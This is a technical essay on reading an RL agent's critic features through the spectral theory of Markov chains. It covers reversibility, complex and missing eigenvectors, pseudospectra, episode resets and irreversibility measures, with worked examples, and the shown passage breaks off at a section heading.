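# Reading an agent's critic when its environment runs one way: non-reversible transitions, complex eigenvectors and their substitutes

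## The reversible case, in which value features resemble a map

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents contain a critic, today usually a neural network, that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its present situation onward. The network computes many intermediate numbers to make that prediction, and researchers who study the inside of trained networks (interpreters, for short) would like to know what those numbers represent. One hope, from a mathematical literature about two decades old, is that they form something like a map. For an agent moving about a building, the numbers would be similar for places a short walk apart and would change suddenly at a narrow door. The mathematics behind this hope is cleanest when, in the long run, the agent moves between any two places equally often in both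 directions.

### Values, successors and features

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Averaging over the actions of a fixed policy gives a Markov chain. Entry (s, s') of its transition matrix P is the probability of moving from s to s' in one step, and a vector r holds the expected immediate reward in each state.

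The value V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from s, in which a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its size, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, V = r + γPV, and so

V = (I − γP)^(-1) r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

The matrix in front of r is the successor representation M, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Its entry (s, s') is the expected discounted number of visits to s' from a start in s. M contains no rewards, and an agent can learn it from experience alone. In the update rule that Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) give in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, after each observed step from s to s', the agent moves its estimate of M(s, j) a little towards a target of γ times its estimate of M(s', j), plus 1 if j is s.

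A neural critic usually ends in a linear layer, so its predictions are Φw, where each row of Φ holds the last hidden layer's activations for one state and w is a vector of weights. Each column of Φ is a feature, a function on the states. The predictions the critic can express depend only on the span of the features, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If the features are replaced by mixtures of one another with the same span, w can be adjusted to keep every prediction the same.

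Monte Carlo training moves a critic's prediction towards the return that the agent went on to collect. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves it towards the reward of one step plus γ times the critic's own prediction at the next state, so the target shifts as the critic learns. According to *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), how features emerge under such updates in real networks is still poorly understood. The theory below covers which features a critic would do well to have, but not whether training produces them.

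### What reversibility buys

If the chain can get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period, it settles into a unique stationary distribution d, where d(s) is the share of time it spends in state s in the long run. If D is the diagonal matrix of these shares, the entry (s, s') of DP is the long-run frequency of the step from s to s'. The chain is reversible if every step is as frequent as its opposite, so that its long-run behavior is statistically the same forwards and backwards. This condition, d(s)P(s, s') = d(s')P(s', s), makes DP symmetric.

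Kolmogorov's criterion, which Seabrook and Wiskott (2022) present in *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains*, tests for reversibility without needing the stationary distribution. A chain is reversible exactly when, for every closed loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions.

When DP is symmetric, P has real eigenvalues and a full set of real eigenvectors, the functions φ on states that P only rescales (Pφ = λφ). Multiplying a symmetric matrix by the same diagonal matrix on both sides keeps it symmetric, so S = D^(1/2) P D^(-1/2) = D^(-1/2) (DP) D^(-1/2) is symmetric too. Every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular real eigenvectors. If u is one of these eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalue λ, then φ = D^(-1/2) u satisfies Pφ = λφ. The resulting eigenvectors of P are orthogonal under the stationary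 distribution, meaning that the sum over states of d(s)φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s) is zero for any two different ones, φᵢ and φⱼ.

M has the same eigenvectors as P. If Pφ = λφ, then (I − γP)φ = (1 − γλ)φ, and inverting gives Mφ = φ/(1 − γλ). Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) point out in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* that this step does not need reversibility. When the eigenvalues are real, 1/(1 − γλ) also grows with λ, so P and M rank their eigenvectors in the same order.

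If φ is scaled so that the sum of d(s)φ(s)² is 1, then for a reversible chain 1 − λ is half the average squared change in φ over one step. An eigenvector with λ near 1 therefore varies slowly along the agent's path, and one with λ near −1 flips sign at almost every step. The quantity 1 − λ is also the eigenvalue of the normalised graph Laplacian, I − D^(1/2) P D^(-1/2), which measures how much a function varies between neighbouring points of a network. Its smoothest eigenvectors are the leading eigenvectors of P, up to the factor D^(1/2).

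The value function inherits this smoothness. If the reward is a sum of eigenvectors, r = Σ αₖφₖ, then V = Σ αₖφₖ/(1 − γλₖ). Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, use this expansion to argue that a learner that does not know the reward in advance should keep the eigenvectors with the largest λₖ, since those have the largest multipliers, 1/(1 − γλₖ).

### Two rooms and a door

A simple example has six states. States 1, 2 and 3 form the left room, and states 4, 5 and 6 form the right room. All states within a room are neighbours, and a door joins states 3 and 4. The agent moves to a neighbouring state at random, so the chain is reversible. It spends 1/7 of its time in each of the four inner states and 3/14 in each of the two door states.

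| Eigenvalue λ of P | Eigenvector on states 1 to 6 | 1/(1 − γλ), γ = 0.9 | 1/(1 − γλ), γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.795 | 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1 | 3.52 | 1.66 |
| −0.167 | 1, 1, −1.33, −1.33, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| −0.629 | 1, 1, −2.26, 2.26, −1, −1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The first eigenvector is constant, as it is for every chain. The second is positive in the left room and negative in the right, so its sign identifies the room. At γ = 0.9 its multiplier is four times the next largest. At γ = 0.5 the ratio falls below two, because a short-sighted agent's values depend mostly on nearby rewards and little on the layout of the building.

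If state 6 has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the true values of states 1 to 6 are 0.79, 0.79, 0.97, 1.64, 1.91 and 2.60. A critic that uses only the first two eigenvectors as features, weighted as in the expansion above, predicts 0.73, 0.73, 1.02, 1.84, 2.13 and 2.13. The predicted difference between the rooms is roughly correct, but the two inner states of the right room get the same value even though only one holds the reward. For some rewards, these two features are useless. If state 1 has a reward of +1 and state 2 has −1, the reward is itself the fourth eigenvector, the value function is 0.69 times that eigenvector, and the first two features contribute nothing. Mahadevan and Maggioni report an example of this kind from Marek Petrik, call it somewhat pathological, and leave it to experiment whether such rewards occur in practice.

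Adding a second door, between states 2 and 5, lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.795 to 0.577. The agent changes rooms more often, so any function that separates the rooms must change faster along its path. Cheeger's inequality, which Mahadevan and Maggioni take from Fan Chung's work on graphs, generalizes this relationship. Each way of cutting the states into two groups has a ratio, which is the number of links cut divided by the number of link-ends in the group that has fewer. If h is the smallest ratio over all cuts, then 1 − λ₂ lies between h²/2 and 2h. With one door, h is 1/7 and the bounds are 0.010 and 0.286, around a true value of 0.205. With two doors, h is 1/4 and the bounds are 0.031 and 0.5, around a true value of 0.423. The bounds are loose, but they guarantee that there is a bottleneck between groups of states when the second eigenvalue is close to 1.

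### What an interpreter could read

Suppose the chain is reversible and the critic's features span the same set of functions as the first k eigenvectors of P. The features may be arbitrary mixtures of those eigenvectors, so a single neuron may show no recognizable pattern. But an interpreter with enough recorded transitions to see how the features change from one step to the next can undo the mixing and recover the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. Where two eigenvalues coincide, as they often do in symmetric environments, the interpreter recovers only the plane the two eigenvectors span, with no preferred axes within it. The signs and steep slopes of the leading eigenvectors show the regions and the passages between them, and the eigenvalues bound how narrow the passages are.

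The eigenvectors also give distances between states. Scaling each one to unit length under d and multiplying it by 1/(1 − γλ) produces a set of coordinates. With all the eigenvectors included, the straight-line distance between two states in these coordinates equals the distance between their rows of M, with each squared difference in column s' weighted by 1/d(s'). So two states are close if the agent's future visits from them are alike, which is different from being few steps apart. In the one-door example at γ = 0.9, the distance is 3.0 between states 1 and 3 and 5.2 between states 3 and 4, although each pair is separated by one step. States 1 and 6, separated by three steps, are at 8.5. An interpreter who reads a critic's features as a floor plan will therefore draw doors as longer than they are. With the second eigenvector alone, the three distances are 1.7, 4.9 and 8.3, so the leading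 features keep nearly all of the distance between the rooms and lose much of the detail inside them.

### Proto-value functions and eigenoptions

Well before anyone looked for these eigenvectors inside neural critics, Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, proposed using them as features to represent every value function on a given state space, whatever the reward. He built the graph of a three-room grid world with 1,260 states, took the smoothest eigenvectors of its Laplacian, and used them to fit the optimal value function for a single goal at γ = 0.99. The fit was recognisable with ten eigenvectors and fairly accurate with twenty.

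Two years later Mahadevan and Maggioni had an agent collect its own data. The agent took a random walk through a two-room grid with 57 accessible states, and they built an undirected graph from the 3,463 samples it collected. The second eigenvector was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, as in the six-state example, and the third varied in only one of the rooms. About 20 eigenvectors for each action were enough to produce a near-optimal policy. These experiments are good evidence that a few map-like features can represent values well, but not that a critic finds such features by itself, because in both papers the researchers computed the eigenvectors and gave them to the learner.

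*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) uses the eigenvectors to generate behaviour. The agent receives a reward of e(s') − e(s) for a step from s to s', where e is one of the eigenvectors, and learns a policy that increases e until it can climb no further. The result is called an eigenoption, an option being a course of action that lasts several steps. In a world of four rooms, the first eigenoptions did not lead to the doorways, and only the fifth stopped at one. The two-room example shows why. Its second eigenvector peaks at the states furthest from the door and is steepest at the door states, where its values are in the middle of its range. The peaks of a critic's features are therefore the wrong place to look for bottlenecks.

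Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, then moved the method from the graph to M, which a network can estimate from raw pixels. They rely on a theorem, which they credit to Stachenfeld and colleagues, that under a uniformly random policy M and the normalised Laplacian have the same eigenvectors up to a rescaling, with the largest eigenvalues of M corresponding to the smallest of the Laplacian. They also remark that the usual graph construction, which has symmetric weights, does not naturally handle one-way transitions.

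### The condition underneath

All of this requires DP to be symmetric, and being able to undo every move does not guarantee that. In the six-state example, suppose the agent in state 1 steps to state 2 with probability 0.6 and to state 3 with probability 0.4, and nothing else changes. Every move can still be undone, but the loop 1, 2, 3, 1 now has probability 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1 in one direction and 0.4 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.067 in the other, so the chain fails Kolmogorov's test. A preference for one direction leaves DP symmetric if there is no loop. An agent that drifts rightwards along a closed corridor, one cell at a time, still crosses each boundary equally often in both directions in the long run, because it has no other way back.

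Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) observe that most work on the eigenvectors of M assumes reversibility, sometimes without stating it. They accept this assumption for a grid world under a nearly uniform policy but expect it to fail in general. Mahadevan and Maggioni cite possible complex eigenvalues as one reason for using an undirected graph instead of the true transition matrix. Their two-room task is not reversible, because an agent that reaches the goal reappears in a random interior state, from which it usually cannot return to the goal in one step. Training makes the imbalance worse. A competent agent repeatedly walks to the goal and reappears in a starting state, so it passes through the door almost entirely in one direction.

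## What directed transitions do to eigenvalues and eigenvectors

For an agent that passes through the door mostly in one direction, DP is not symmetric, so the proof that P has a full set of real, orthogonal eigenvectors no longer applies. Four problems can then arise: eigenvalues can be complex, eigenvectors can be non-orthogonal, P can have too few eigenvectors to form a basis, and tiny errors in P can change its eigenvalues a lot. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to mention these problems together. For example, *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) notes that a policy's transition matrix is in general not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be real or orthogonal. But either property can fail without the other, and some of the four problems make interpretation much harder than others.

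### Four failures

P is a real matrix, so complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, with eigenvectors x + iy and x − iy for two real functions x and y. In suitable coordinates, P rotates and shrinks the plane that x and y span, so it does not simply rescale any function in that plane. A pattern over the states travels round a cycle as it fades. Seabrook and Wiskott call this a transient cycle in their tutorial. An interpreter can still work with the plane, which is real, and loses only the preferred axes within it.

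A matrix is normal if it commutes with its conjugate transpose, and normal matrices are exactly those with a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, real or complex. For a Markov chain with transition matrix P, the natural matrix to test is S = D^(1/2) P D^(-1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of stationary probabilities, because eigenvectors of S are orthogonal in the ordinary sense when the corresponding eigenvectors of P are orthogonal under the stationary distribution. S is normal when P commutes with its time reversal P* = D^(-1) P^T D, the transition matrix of the same chain run backwards. A reversible chain has P = P*, so its S is normal, but S is also normal for some non-reversible chains.

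A four-state chain from the same tutorial fails the test even though its eigenvalues are real. From state 1 the agent stays with probability 0.6 or moves to state 3. From states 2 and 3 it stays with probability 0.5 and moves to state 1 or state 4 with probability 0.25 each. From state 4 it stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. The agent can step from 2 to 1 but never from 1 to 2, so the chain is not reversible. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.555, 0.5 and 0.045. The eigenvectors for 0.555 and 0.5 are roughly (1, −0.11, −0.11, −1.02) and (1, 0, −0.25, −1). The angle between them under the stationary distribution is less than 7 degrees, so an interpreter with noisy features would struggle to tell them apart.

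A matrix can lack a complete set of eigenvectors only if an eigenvalue repeats. An eigenvalue's algebraic multiplicity is the number of times it occurs as a root of the characteristic polynomial, and its geometric multiplicity is the number of independent eigenvectors it has. *Generalized Eigenspaces and Pseudospectra of Nonnormal and Defective Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2024) explains that a matrix has a complete set of eigenvectors when the two are equal for every eigenvalue, even if the matrix is not normal. They can differ even in a chain where the agent can get from every state to every other. Seabrook and Wiskott give a five-state example with a complex pair of eigenvalues and a double eigenvalue of 0 that has only one independent eigenvector. They add that nobody fully understands which transition structures produce which of these outcomes.

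The fourth failure concerns estimation. If a matrix's unit-length eigenvectors are the columns of a second matrix, the condition number κ of that second matrix is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches a vector. κ is 1 if the eigenvectors are orthogonal and grows without limit as they approach linear dependence. An error in the first matrix that stretches unit vectors to length at most δ moves its eigenvalues by at most κδ. A normal matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, so small errors move its eigenvalues only slightly.

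### A ring, where direction shows only in the eigenvalues

An agent on a ring of n states steps clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise with probability 1 − p. A full lap has probability p^n clockwise and (1 − p)^n anticlockwise, so by Kolmogorov's criterion the chain is reversible only at p = 1/2. For any p, the agent spends equal time in every state.

The eigenvectors are waves. Let φ(s) = e^(iθs), with θ = 2πk/n so that the wave closes up after a full lap. Averaging φ over the next state gives p e^(iθ(s+1)) + (1 − p) e^(iθ(s−1)), which is φ(s) multiplied by

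λ = p e^(iθ) + (1 − p) e^(−iθ) = cos θ + i(2p − 1) sin θ.

Letting k run from 0 to n − 1 gives n orthogonal eigenvectors, the waves of Fourier analysis, which do not depend on p. Only the imaginary part of the eigenvalues does. The eigenvalues lie on the real line at p = 1/2, on an ellipse for p between 1/2 and 1, and on the unit circle at p = 1. P is normal for all these values of p, so the ring has complex eigenvalues but none of the other three problems.

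If a critic's features span the slowest waves, an interpreter can tell from them that the states form a ring but not which way the agent goes around it, because p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 give the same features. The direction shows in how the features change between steps. With 12 states and p = 0.9, the slowest pair has eigenvalues 0.87 ± 0.40i, so in the plane of this pair the features rotate about 25 degrees and shrink by 5% per step. With p = 0.1, they rotate the other way.

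The value function also depends on direction. Suppose p = 1, γ = 0.9 and one of the 12 states has a reward of 1. The value is 1.39 in that state, 1.25 in the state before it, and 0.44 in the state just past it, from which the agent has 11 steps to go. Slow waves fit such a jump badly. Johns and Mahadevan (2007), in *Constructing basis functions from directed graphs for value function approximation*, point out more generally that value functions in non-reversible problems may not be smooth across adjacent states. As p rises from 1/2 to 1, the multiplier |1/(1 − γλ)| falls from 4.5 to 2.0 for the slowest pair but stays at 0.53 for the fastest wave, so slow waves dominate the value function less.

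Complex eigenvalues also have no single order. Seabrook and Wiskott distinguish ranking by persistence, the size |λ|, from ranking by smoothness, and say that extending smoothness to complex eigenvectors is an open research topic. At p = 1 every eigenvalue of the ring has size 1, so persistence cannot rank them, but ranking by real part still puts the slow waves first. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) uses the ring with n = 3 and p = 1 to show that TD features can rotate without ever settling, which a later section discusses.

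### A corridor that ends, where eigenvectors go missing

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of 20 states, from state 1 to state 20, and then the episode ends. Nothing follows the last state in the critic's equation V = r + γPV, so the last row of P is zero, and the only nonzero entries are 1s just above the diagonal. This matrix is a Jordan block. Applying it to a function shifts the function by one state, (Pφ)(s) = φ(s + 1), with a zero at the end. After 20 shifts every value is zero, so P^20 = 0 (such a matrix is called nilpotent) and every eigenvalue is 0. An eigenvector must therefore satisfy φ(s + 1) = 0 all along the corridor, so the matrix has only one eigenvector, up to scaling, and it is nonzero only in state 1.

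With a reward of 1 in state 20 and γ = 0.9, the value function rises smoothly from 0.14 to 1, yet no combination of eigenvectors of P or M can express it. M also stretches some functions by a factor of 6.8, even though its eigenvalues are all 1 and a normal matrix with those eigenvalues would stretch nothing.

Suppose next that the agent returns from state 20 to state 1 with a small probability ε and otherwise finishes as before. The eigenvector equation becomes φ(s + 1) = λφ(s) along the corridor and εφ(1) = λφ(20) at its end. So φ(s) = λ^(s−1) and λ^20 = ε, and the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a circle of radius ε^(1/20). If ε is one in a million, the agent returns about once in a million walks, and this changes each state's value by at most about one ten-millionth. Yet all 20 eigenvalues move from 0 to a magnitude of 0.50. There are now 20 eigenvectors, but those of neighbouring eigenvalues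 are only 12 degrees apart, and κ is about 500,000.

The pseudospectrum describes this behaviour. Trefethen (2018), in *Nonnormality and pseudospectra*, defines the δ-pseudospectrum of a matrix A as the set of all eigenvalues of A + E, over all errors E of size below δ. Equivalently, it is the set of numbers z for which (zI − A)^(-1) stretches some vector by more than 1/δ. If A is normal, this set consists of discs of radius δ around the eigenvalues. If A is not normal, the set is larger, but it stays within discs of radius κδ when A has a full set of eigenvectors (*Hermitian zero modes protected by nonnormality*, 2020). For a Jordan block with N rows, it is a single disc of radius about δ^(1/N) (*Explicit Bounds for the Pseudospectra of Various Classes of Matrices and Operators*, 2015). Embree (2017) shows that an error of rank one can reach any point of a pseudospectrum, and adding one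 return edge to the corridor is such an error.

The second definition also explains why the critic's predictions are stable when the eigenvalues are not. M equals 1/γ times (zI − P)^(-1) at z = 1/γ, which is 1.11 for γ = 0.9. This is far outside the disc of radius 0.50, so the error barely changes M. It barely changes M's singular vectors either, which is one advantage of the third view below.

These errors arise in ordinary computation. *Spectral properties of random perturbations of non-normal Toeplitz matrices* (2025) describes a Jordan block of 1,000 rows in a randomly rotated basis. The rotation leaves every eigenvalue at 0, but when Mathematica computed them, most came out near the unit circle. *Perturbations of Jordan Matrices* reports the same pattern for 100 rows and a deliberate random error of size 10^(-10). An interpreter faces a similar problem, because a critic's features typically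 mix functions on the states. Networks usually compute in single precision, with rounding errors of about 6 × 10^(-8). By the rule for Jordan blocks, errors of that size can spread the eigenvalues of the 20-state corridor over a disc of radius 0.44. Embree and Trefethen, numerical analysts who maintain a website on the subject, warn that predictions from eigenvalues often fail to match observations when the matrix is not normal.

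### A biased walk that is reversible after all

P can be asymmetric without causing any of these problems. Seabrook and Wiskott consider 100 states in a line, where the agent steps right with probability 0.52 and left with probability 0.48, and stays put when a step would take it off the end. P is asymmetric, but the chain is reversible because a line has no loops. The stationary probability grows by a factor of 0.52/0.48 with each state to the right, so the last state gets about 2,800 times as many visits as the first.

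Let p be the probability of a step to the right and q = 1 − p. Away from the ends, the symmetric matrix S has the same entry, √(pq), for steps in both directions, as it would for an unbiased walk. Its eigenvalues are all real: 1, and 2√(pq) cos(πk/N) for k from 1 to N − 1. The eigenvectors of S are waves, except for the one with eigenvalue 1. Converting them to eigenvectors of P multiplies each wave by (q/p)^(s/2), so in the 100-state example the height of the wave shrinks about 53-fold from left to right. These features therefore vary most at the left end, which the agent hardly visits. The eigenvectors of P are orthogonal when weighted by the stationary distribution, and all of the reversible theory applies to them.

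However, reversibility protects the eigenvalues only against errors that are small under the same weighting. On a line of 20 states with p = 0.9, the unweighted κ can be as high as 3^19, or about 1.2 billion. An interpreter who estimates P with similar accuracy in every state would get unreliable eigenvalues even from a reversible chain, and in practice the estimates are worst in the states with the fewest visits. *Hermitian zero modes protected by nonnormality* describes a similar physical model, in which hopping along a line is stronger in one direction. A small perturbation that connects the two ends moves the model's eigenvalues close to those of the corresponding ring. So a rare shortcut from one end of a biased line to the other can replace real eigenvalues with complex ones.

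### Where irreversibility comes from in agents

The simplest source of non-reversibility is a one-way move, such as a drop from a ledge that the agent cannot climb. If the agent can step from s to s' but never directly back, the long-run frequencies of the two moves cannot match, even if the agent can return by a longer route.

Consumable items have a similar effect at a larger scale. If the agent has to pick up a key, for example, the state must record whether it has done so, and the key never returns to its place within an episode. With the states before the pickup listed first, P is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its two diagonal blocks. The off-diagonal block, which holds the one-way transitions between them, does not affect the eigenvalues, although these transitions may be the most important fact about the task. If the agent must collect several items one after another,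 with the same chance of finding the next one in every cell, the blocks for the intermediate stages are identical. Their eigenvalues then repeat, and P has fewer independent eigenvectors than states, as in the corridor.

Momentum makes transitions non-reversible even without friction. A state with position 3 and rightward velocity leads to position 4 with rightward velocity, but the reverse transition would require an agent with rightward velocity to move left. The motion is reversible under the physics convention of flipping velocities when time is reversed, but the condition on DP does not include that flip.

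The policy adds asymmetry to the transitions, so the leading eigenvectors can change as an agent learns to head for a goal, even though the walls stay where they are. AI safety researchers are also interested in irreversibility because an agent that cannot undo its actions can do lasting damage. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a measure of irreversibility on several discrete and continuous environments, with safety as one of its aims.

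### Resets and termination

In most training runs, the environment returns the agent to a starting state at the end of each episode. If we count this reset as a transition from state 20 to state 1, the 20-state corridor becomes a ring with p = 1. Its eigenvalues are then the 20 roots of λ^20 = 1, its eigenvectors are orthogonal waves, and P is normal, with κ = 1. If the critic instead stops bootstrapping at termination, so that its target in state 20 is the reward alone, P is the nilpotent matrix with one eigenvector. The agent behaves identically in both cases. As the return probability ε rises from 0 to 1, P changes from the nilpotent matrix to the ring, and its eigenvalues lie on a circle of growing radius. Nearly all of the change happens close to zero, since the radius is already 0.79 at ε = 0.01 and 0.97 at ε = 0.5.

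A third convention keeps the agent in an absorbing end state forever. The stationary distribution d(s) is then zero everywhere else, so the time reversal P*, which requires dividing by d(s), does not exist.

TD learning combines two of these conventions. The critic updates each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it, and those frequencies come from the chain with resets, while the targets come from the chain that terminates. For the corridor, D is uniform and P is nilpotent. An analysis of a critic that assumes D is the stationary distribution of P describes a continuing task, and its eigenvectors may have little to do with those of an episodic one. One advantage of termination is that the sum I + P + P² + … is finite without discounting. This sum is the fundamental matrix of an absorbing chain, and it gives the expected number of visits to each state before the episode ends.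 Seabrook and Wiskott compare M with it in their later paper.

Resets do much less damage to the eigenvectors when they are equally likely in every state. The corridor's eigenvectors are harmed because the episode ends in one particular place. Suppose instead that at every step the episode ends with probability 1 − α and the agent restarts from a fixed distribution of starting states. The random surfer model that Seabrook and Wiskott describe, which comes from Google's PageRank algorithm, is the case in which the agent may restart anywhere. If Pφ = λφ and φ is not constant, then φ plus a suitable constant is an eigenvector of the new chain, with eigenvalue αλ. In the two-room example with a 10% chance of a restart in state 1, the second eigenvalue drops from 0.795 to 0.716, and the second eigenvector still separates the rooms. If the critic treats the random ending as termination, the eigenvectors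 do not change, and α acts as an extra discount factor.

When a time limit cuts an episode short, some implementations treat the cut as termination. Others bootstrap from the state the agent would have reached next, which leaves P unchanged. An interpreter therefore needs to know how the training code handles the end of an episode before deciding which matrix the critic's features might reflect.

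*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids eigenvectors by using a matrix with one row per non-terminal state and one column per terminal state. The matrix is not square, so it has no eigenvectors, and the paper defines it for any non-reversible dynamics. The method needs clearly marked terminal states and some prior knowledge of them.

### Measuring irreversibility

The most direct measure of non-reversibility is the net flow on each edge, d(s)P(s, s') − d(s')P(s', s). It is zero on every edge exactly when the chain is reversible, and a nonzero value means that the agent crosses that edge more often in one direction than in the other. In the two-room example, if the agent leaves state 1 for state 2 with probability 0.6 and for state 3 with probability 0.4, the net flow is 1/101 on each side of the left room's triangle and zero everywhere else. On average, the agent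 makes one more lap in the favoured direction than in the other every 101 steps.

Entropy production combines the flows into one number, the sum over all steps of d(s)P(s, s') ln[d(s)P(s, s') / d(s')P(s', s)]. *Information decomposition reveals hidden high-order contributions to temporal irreversibility* (2023) expresses it as the divergence between the forward and backward processes. For the two rooms it is the net flow times the logarithm of the ratio in Kolmogorov's criterion, (1/101) × ln 1.5, or 0.004 nats per step (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A single strictly one-way move makes it infinite, so it cannot rank environments that contain ledges.

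Departure from normality is the square root of the difference between the sum of the squared entries of S and the sum of |λ|². It is zero exactly when S is normal.

| Chain | Complex eigenvalues | Largest net flow | Entropy production (nats per step) | Departure from normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 12 states, p = 0.9 | yes | 0.067 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Biased line | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rooms, 0.6 against 0.4 in state 1 | no | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
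| Four-state chain | no | 0.059 | infinite | 0.47 |
| Corridor, resets counted | yes | 0.050 | infinite | 0 |
| Corridor, terminating (uniform D) | no | not defined | not defined | 4.36 |

The measures disagree because they measure different properties. The ring is strongly irreversible, but its eigenvectors are orthogonal. Complex eigenvalues are a poor gauge of both irreversibility and how far the eigenvectors are from orthogonal. In the two-room chain, all eigenvalues are real at a preference of 0.6, but at 0.7 two of them have merged and split into the complex pair −0.59 ± 0.05i. *Event-chain Monte Carlo* (2021) notes more generally that the size of the imaginary parts does not by itself indicate how far a chain is from reversible, since non-reversible chains may have only real eigenvalues.

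*Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) defines a reversibility coefficient specifically for critics. Let A = D(I − γP), the matrix that drives expected TD updates, and let S_A and R_A be its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The coefficient is the smallest value of (‖S_A V‖² + ‖AV‖²)/‖R_A V‖² over all nonzero functions V, and it is infinite for a reversible chain. The paper proves that TD learning reaches the true value function from any starting point if the coefficient exceeds the condition number of the network's tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update at one state changes the predictions at others. For a large ring the coefficient is about 1 + 2(1 − γ²)/(γ²(2p − 1)²), which is 1.04 at p = 1 and γ = 0.99. A condition number is at least 1, so on a directed ring the theorem covers only networks whose updates hardly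 generalise between states. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TD may well converge without it.

Such measures can be biased low when applied to a critic's activations, because the features may merge different states. *Tightest bound on hidden entropy production from partially observed dynamics* (2021) shows that the irreversibility of a partial record underestimates the true entropy production, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives the same lower bound for brain recordings. So although a strong arrow of time in the features is good evidence of directed dynamics, its absence is only weak evidence that the dynamics are reversible.

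There seem to be no published values of net flow, entropy production or departure from normality for standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. The nearest work is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026). They trained one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one in six environments, including LunarLander, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, then used the difference between the models' log-likelihoods to detect anomalies. They do not claim that this difference estimates entropy production, and a forward model alone detected anomalies about as well, so we can learn little from the experiment about how irreversible the six environments are. They also cite Barkley and colleagues, who found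 that adding time-reversed transitions to an agent's training data helped in reversible systems and hurt where the symmetry failed.

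## First view: symmetrise the dynamics

The oldest response to these problems is to replace P with a similar reversible chain and use that chain's eigenvectors. *Learning To Plan Using Harmonic Analysis Of Diffusion Models* (Mahadevan, Osentoski and colleagues, 2007) avoids working with P itself because its eigenvalues may be complex, an agent may need many samples to estimate it, and it changes whenever the policy does. The paper instead uses a random walk on an undirected graph, in which one observed step between two states is enough to link them.

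Their argument assumes that value functions are typically smooth. A state's value depends on the values of neighbouring states, so values should vary slowly over the graph, and slowly varying features should fit them. These features do not need to record which way the agent crosses each link. The argument is weak for non-reversible problems because, as Johns and Mahadevan pointed out, adjacent states can then have very different values.

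### The symmetrised operator

An undirected graph with equal weights loses more than direction, because it also ignores how often the agent takes each step. A better version keeps the frequencies. DP holds the long-run frequency of every step, and like any square matrix it is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

DP = (DP + P^T D)/2 + (DP − P^T D)/2.

The entries of the antisymmetric part are half the net flows. Dropping that part and dividing each row by d(s) gives the symmetrised operator R and its Laplacian L:

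R = (P + P*)/2, L = I − R = I − (P + P*)/2.

R is a transition matrix. An agent following R tosses a fair coin at each step and moves by P on heads and by the time reversal P* on tails. It spends the same share of time in each state as the original agent, and DR is symmetric, so the reversible theory applies to R. L therefore has a full set of real, orthogonal eigenvectors. In this section, 0 = λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … are the eigenvalues of L, so the slowest features have the smallest λ.

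Fan Chung arrived at nearly the same operator in 2005. Her Laplacian for directed graphs, D^(1/2) L D^(-1/2), has the same eigenvalues as L, and its eigenvectors are those of L multiplied by D^(1/2). Mahadevan and colleagues give an unnormalised form, DL, whose eigenvectors differ from those of L unless the agent spends equal time in every state.

Chung also proved a Cheeger inequality for directed graphs. It holds because an agent must, in the long run, leave any group of states as often as it enters, so the net flow across every cut is zero. Symmetrising removes only the net flow, so it does not change how often the agent crosses a cut, and bottlenecks are preserved. If h is the smallest ratio, over all cuts, of the crossing frequency in one direction to the fraction of time spent on the less visited side, then h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h, as in the reversible case.

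Symmetrising loses the direction of a passage. Suppose the two rooms from the first example have two one-way doors, from state 3 to state 4 and from state 5 to state 2, and the agent chooses at random among the moves open to it. In R, the move from state 4 to state 3 has probability 0.15, although the agent can never make it. The second eigenvalue of R is 0.794, almost the same as the 0.795 for a single two-way door, because each one-way door becomes a two-way door with half the traffic. In the undirected graph they become two full two-way doors, and the eigenvalue is 0.577. The true value, for P, is 0.729.

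Swapping P and P* leaves their average unchanged, so L is identical for a chain and its time reversal. In the two-room example, reversing both doors gives the same L, as long as the agent's move probabilities in the reversed environment are those of P*. No feature or eigenvalue of L can then distinguish the two environments.

### Johns and Mahadevan's one-way doors

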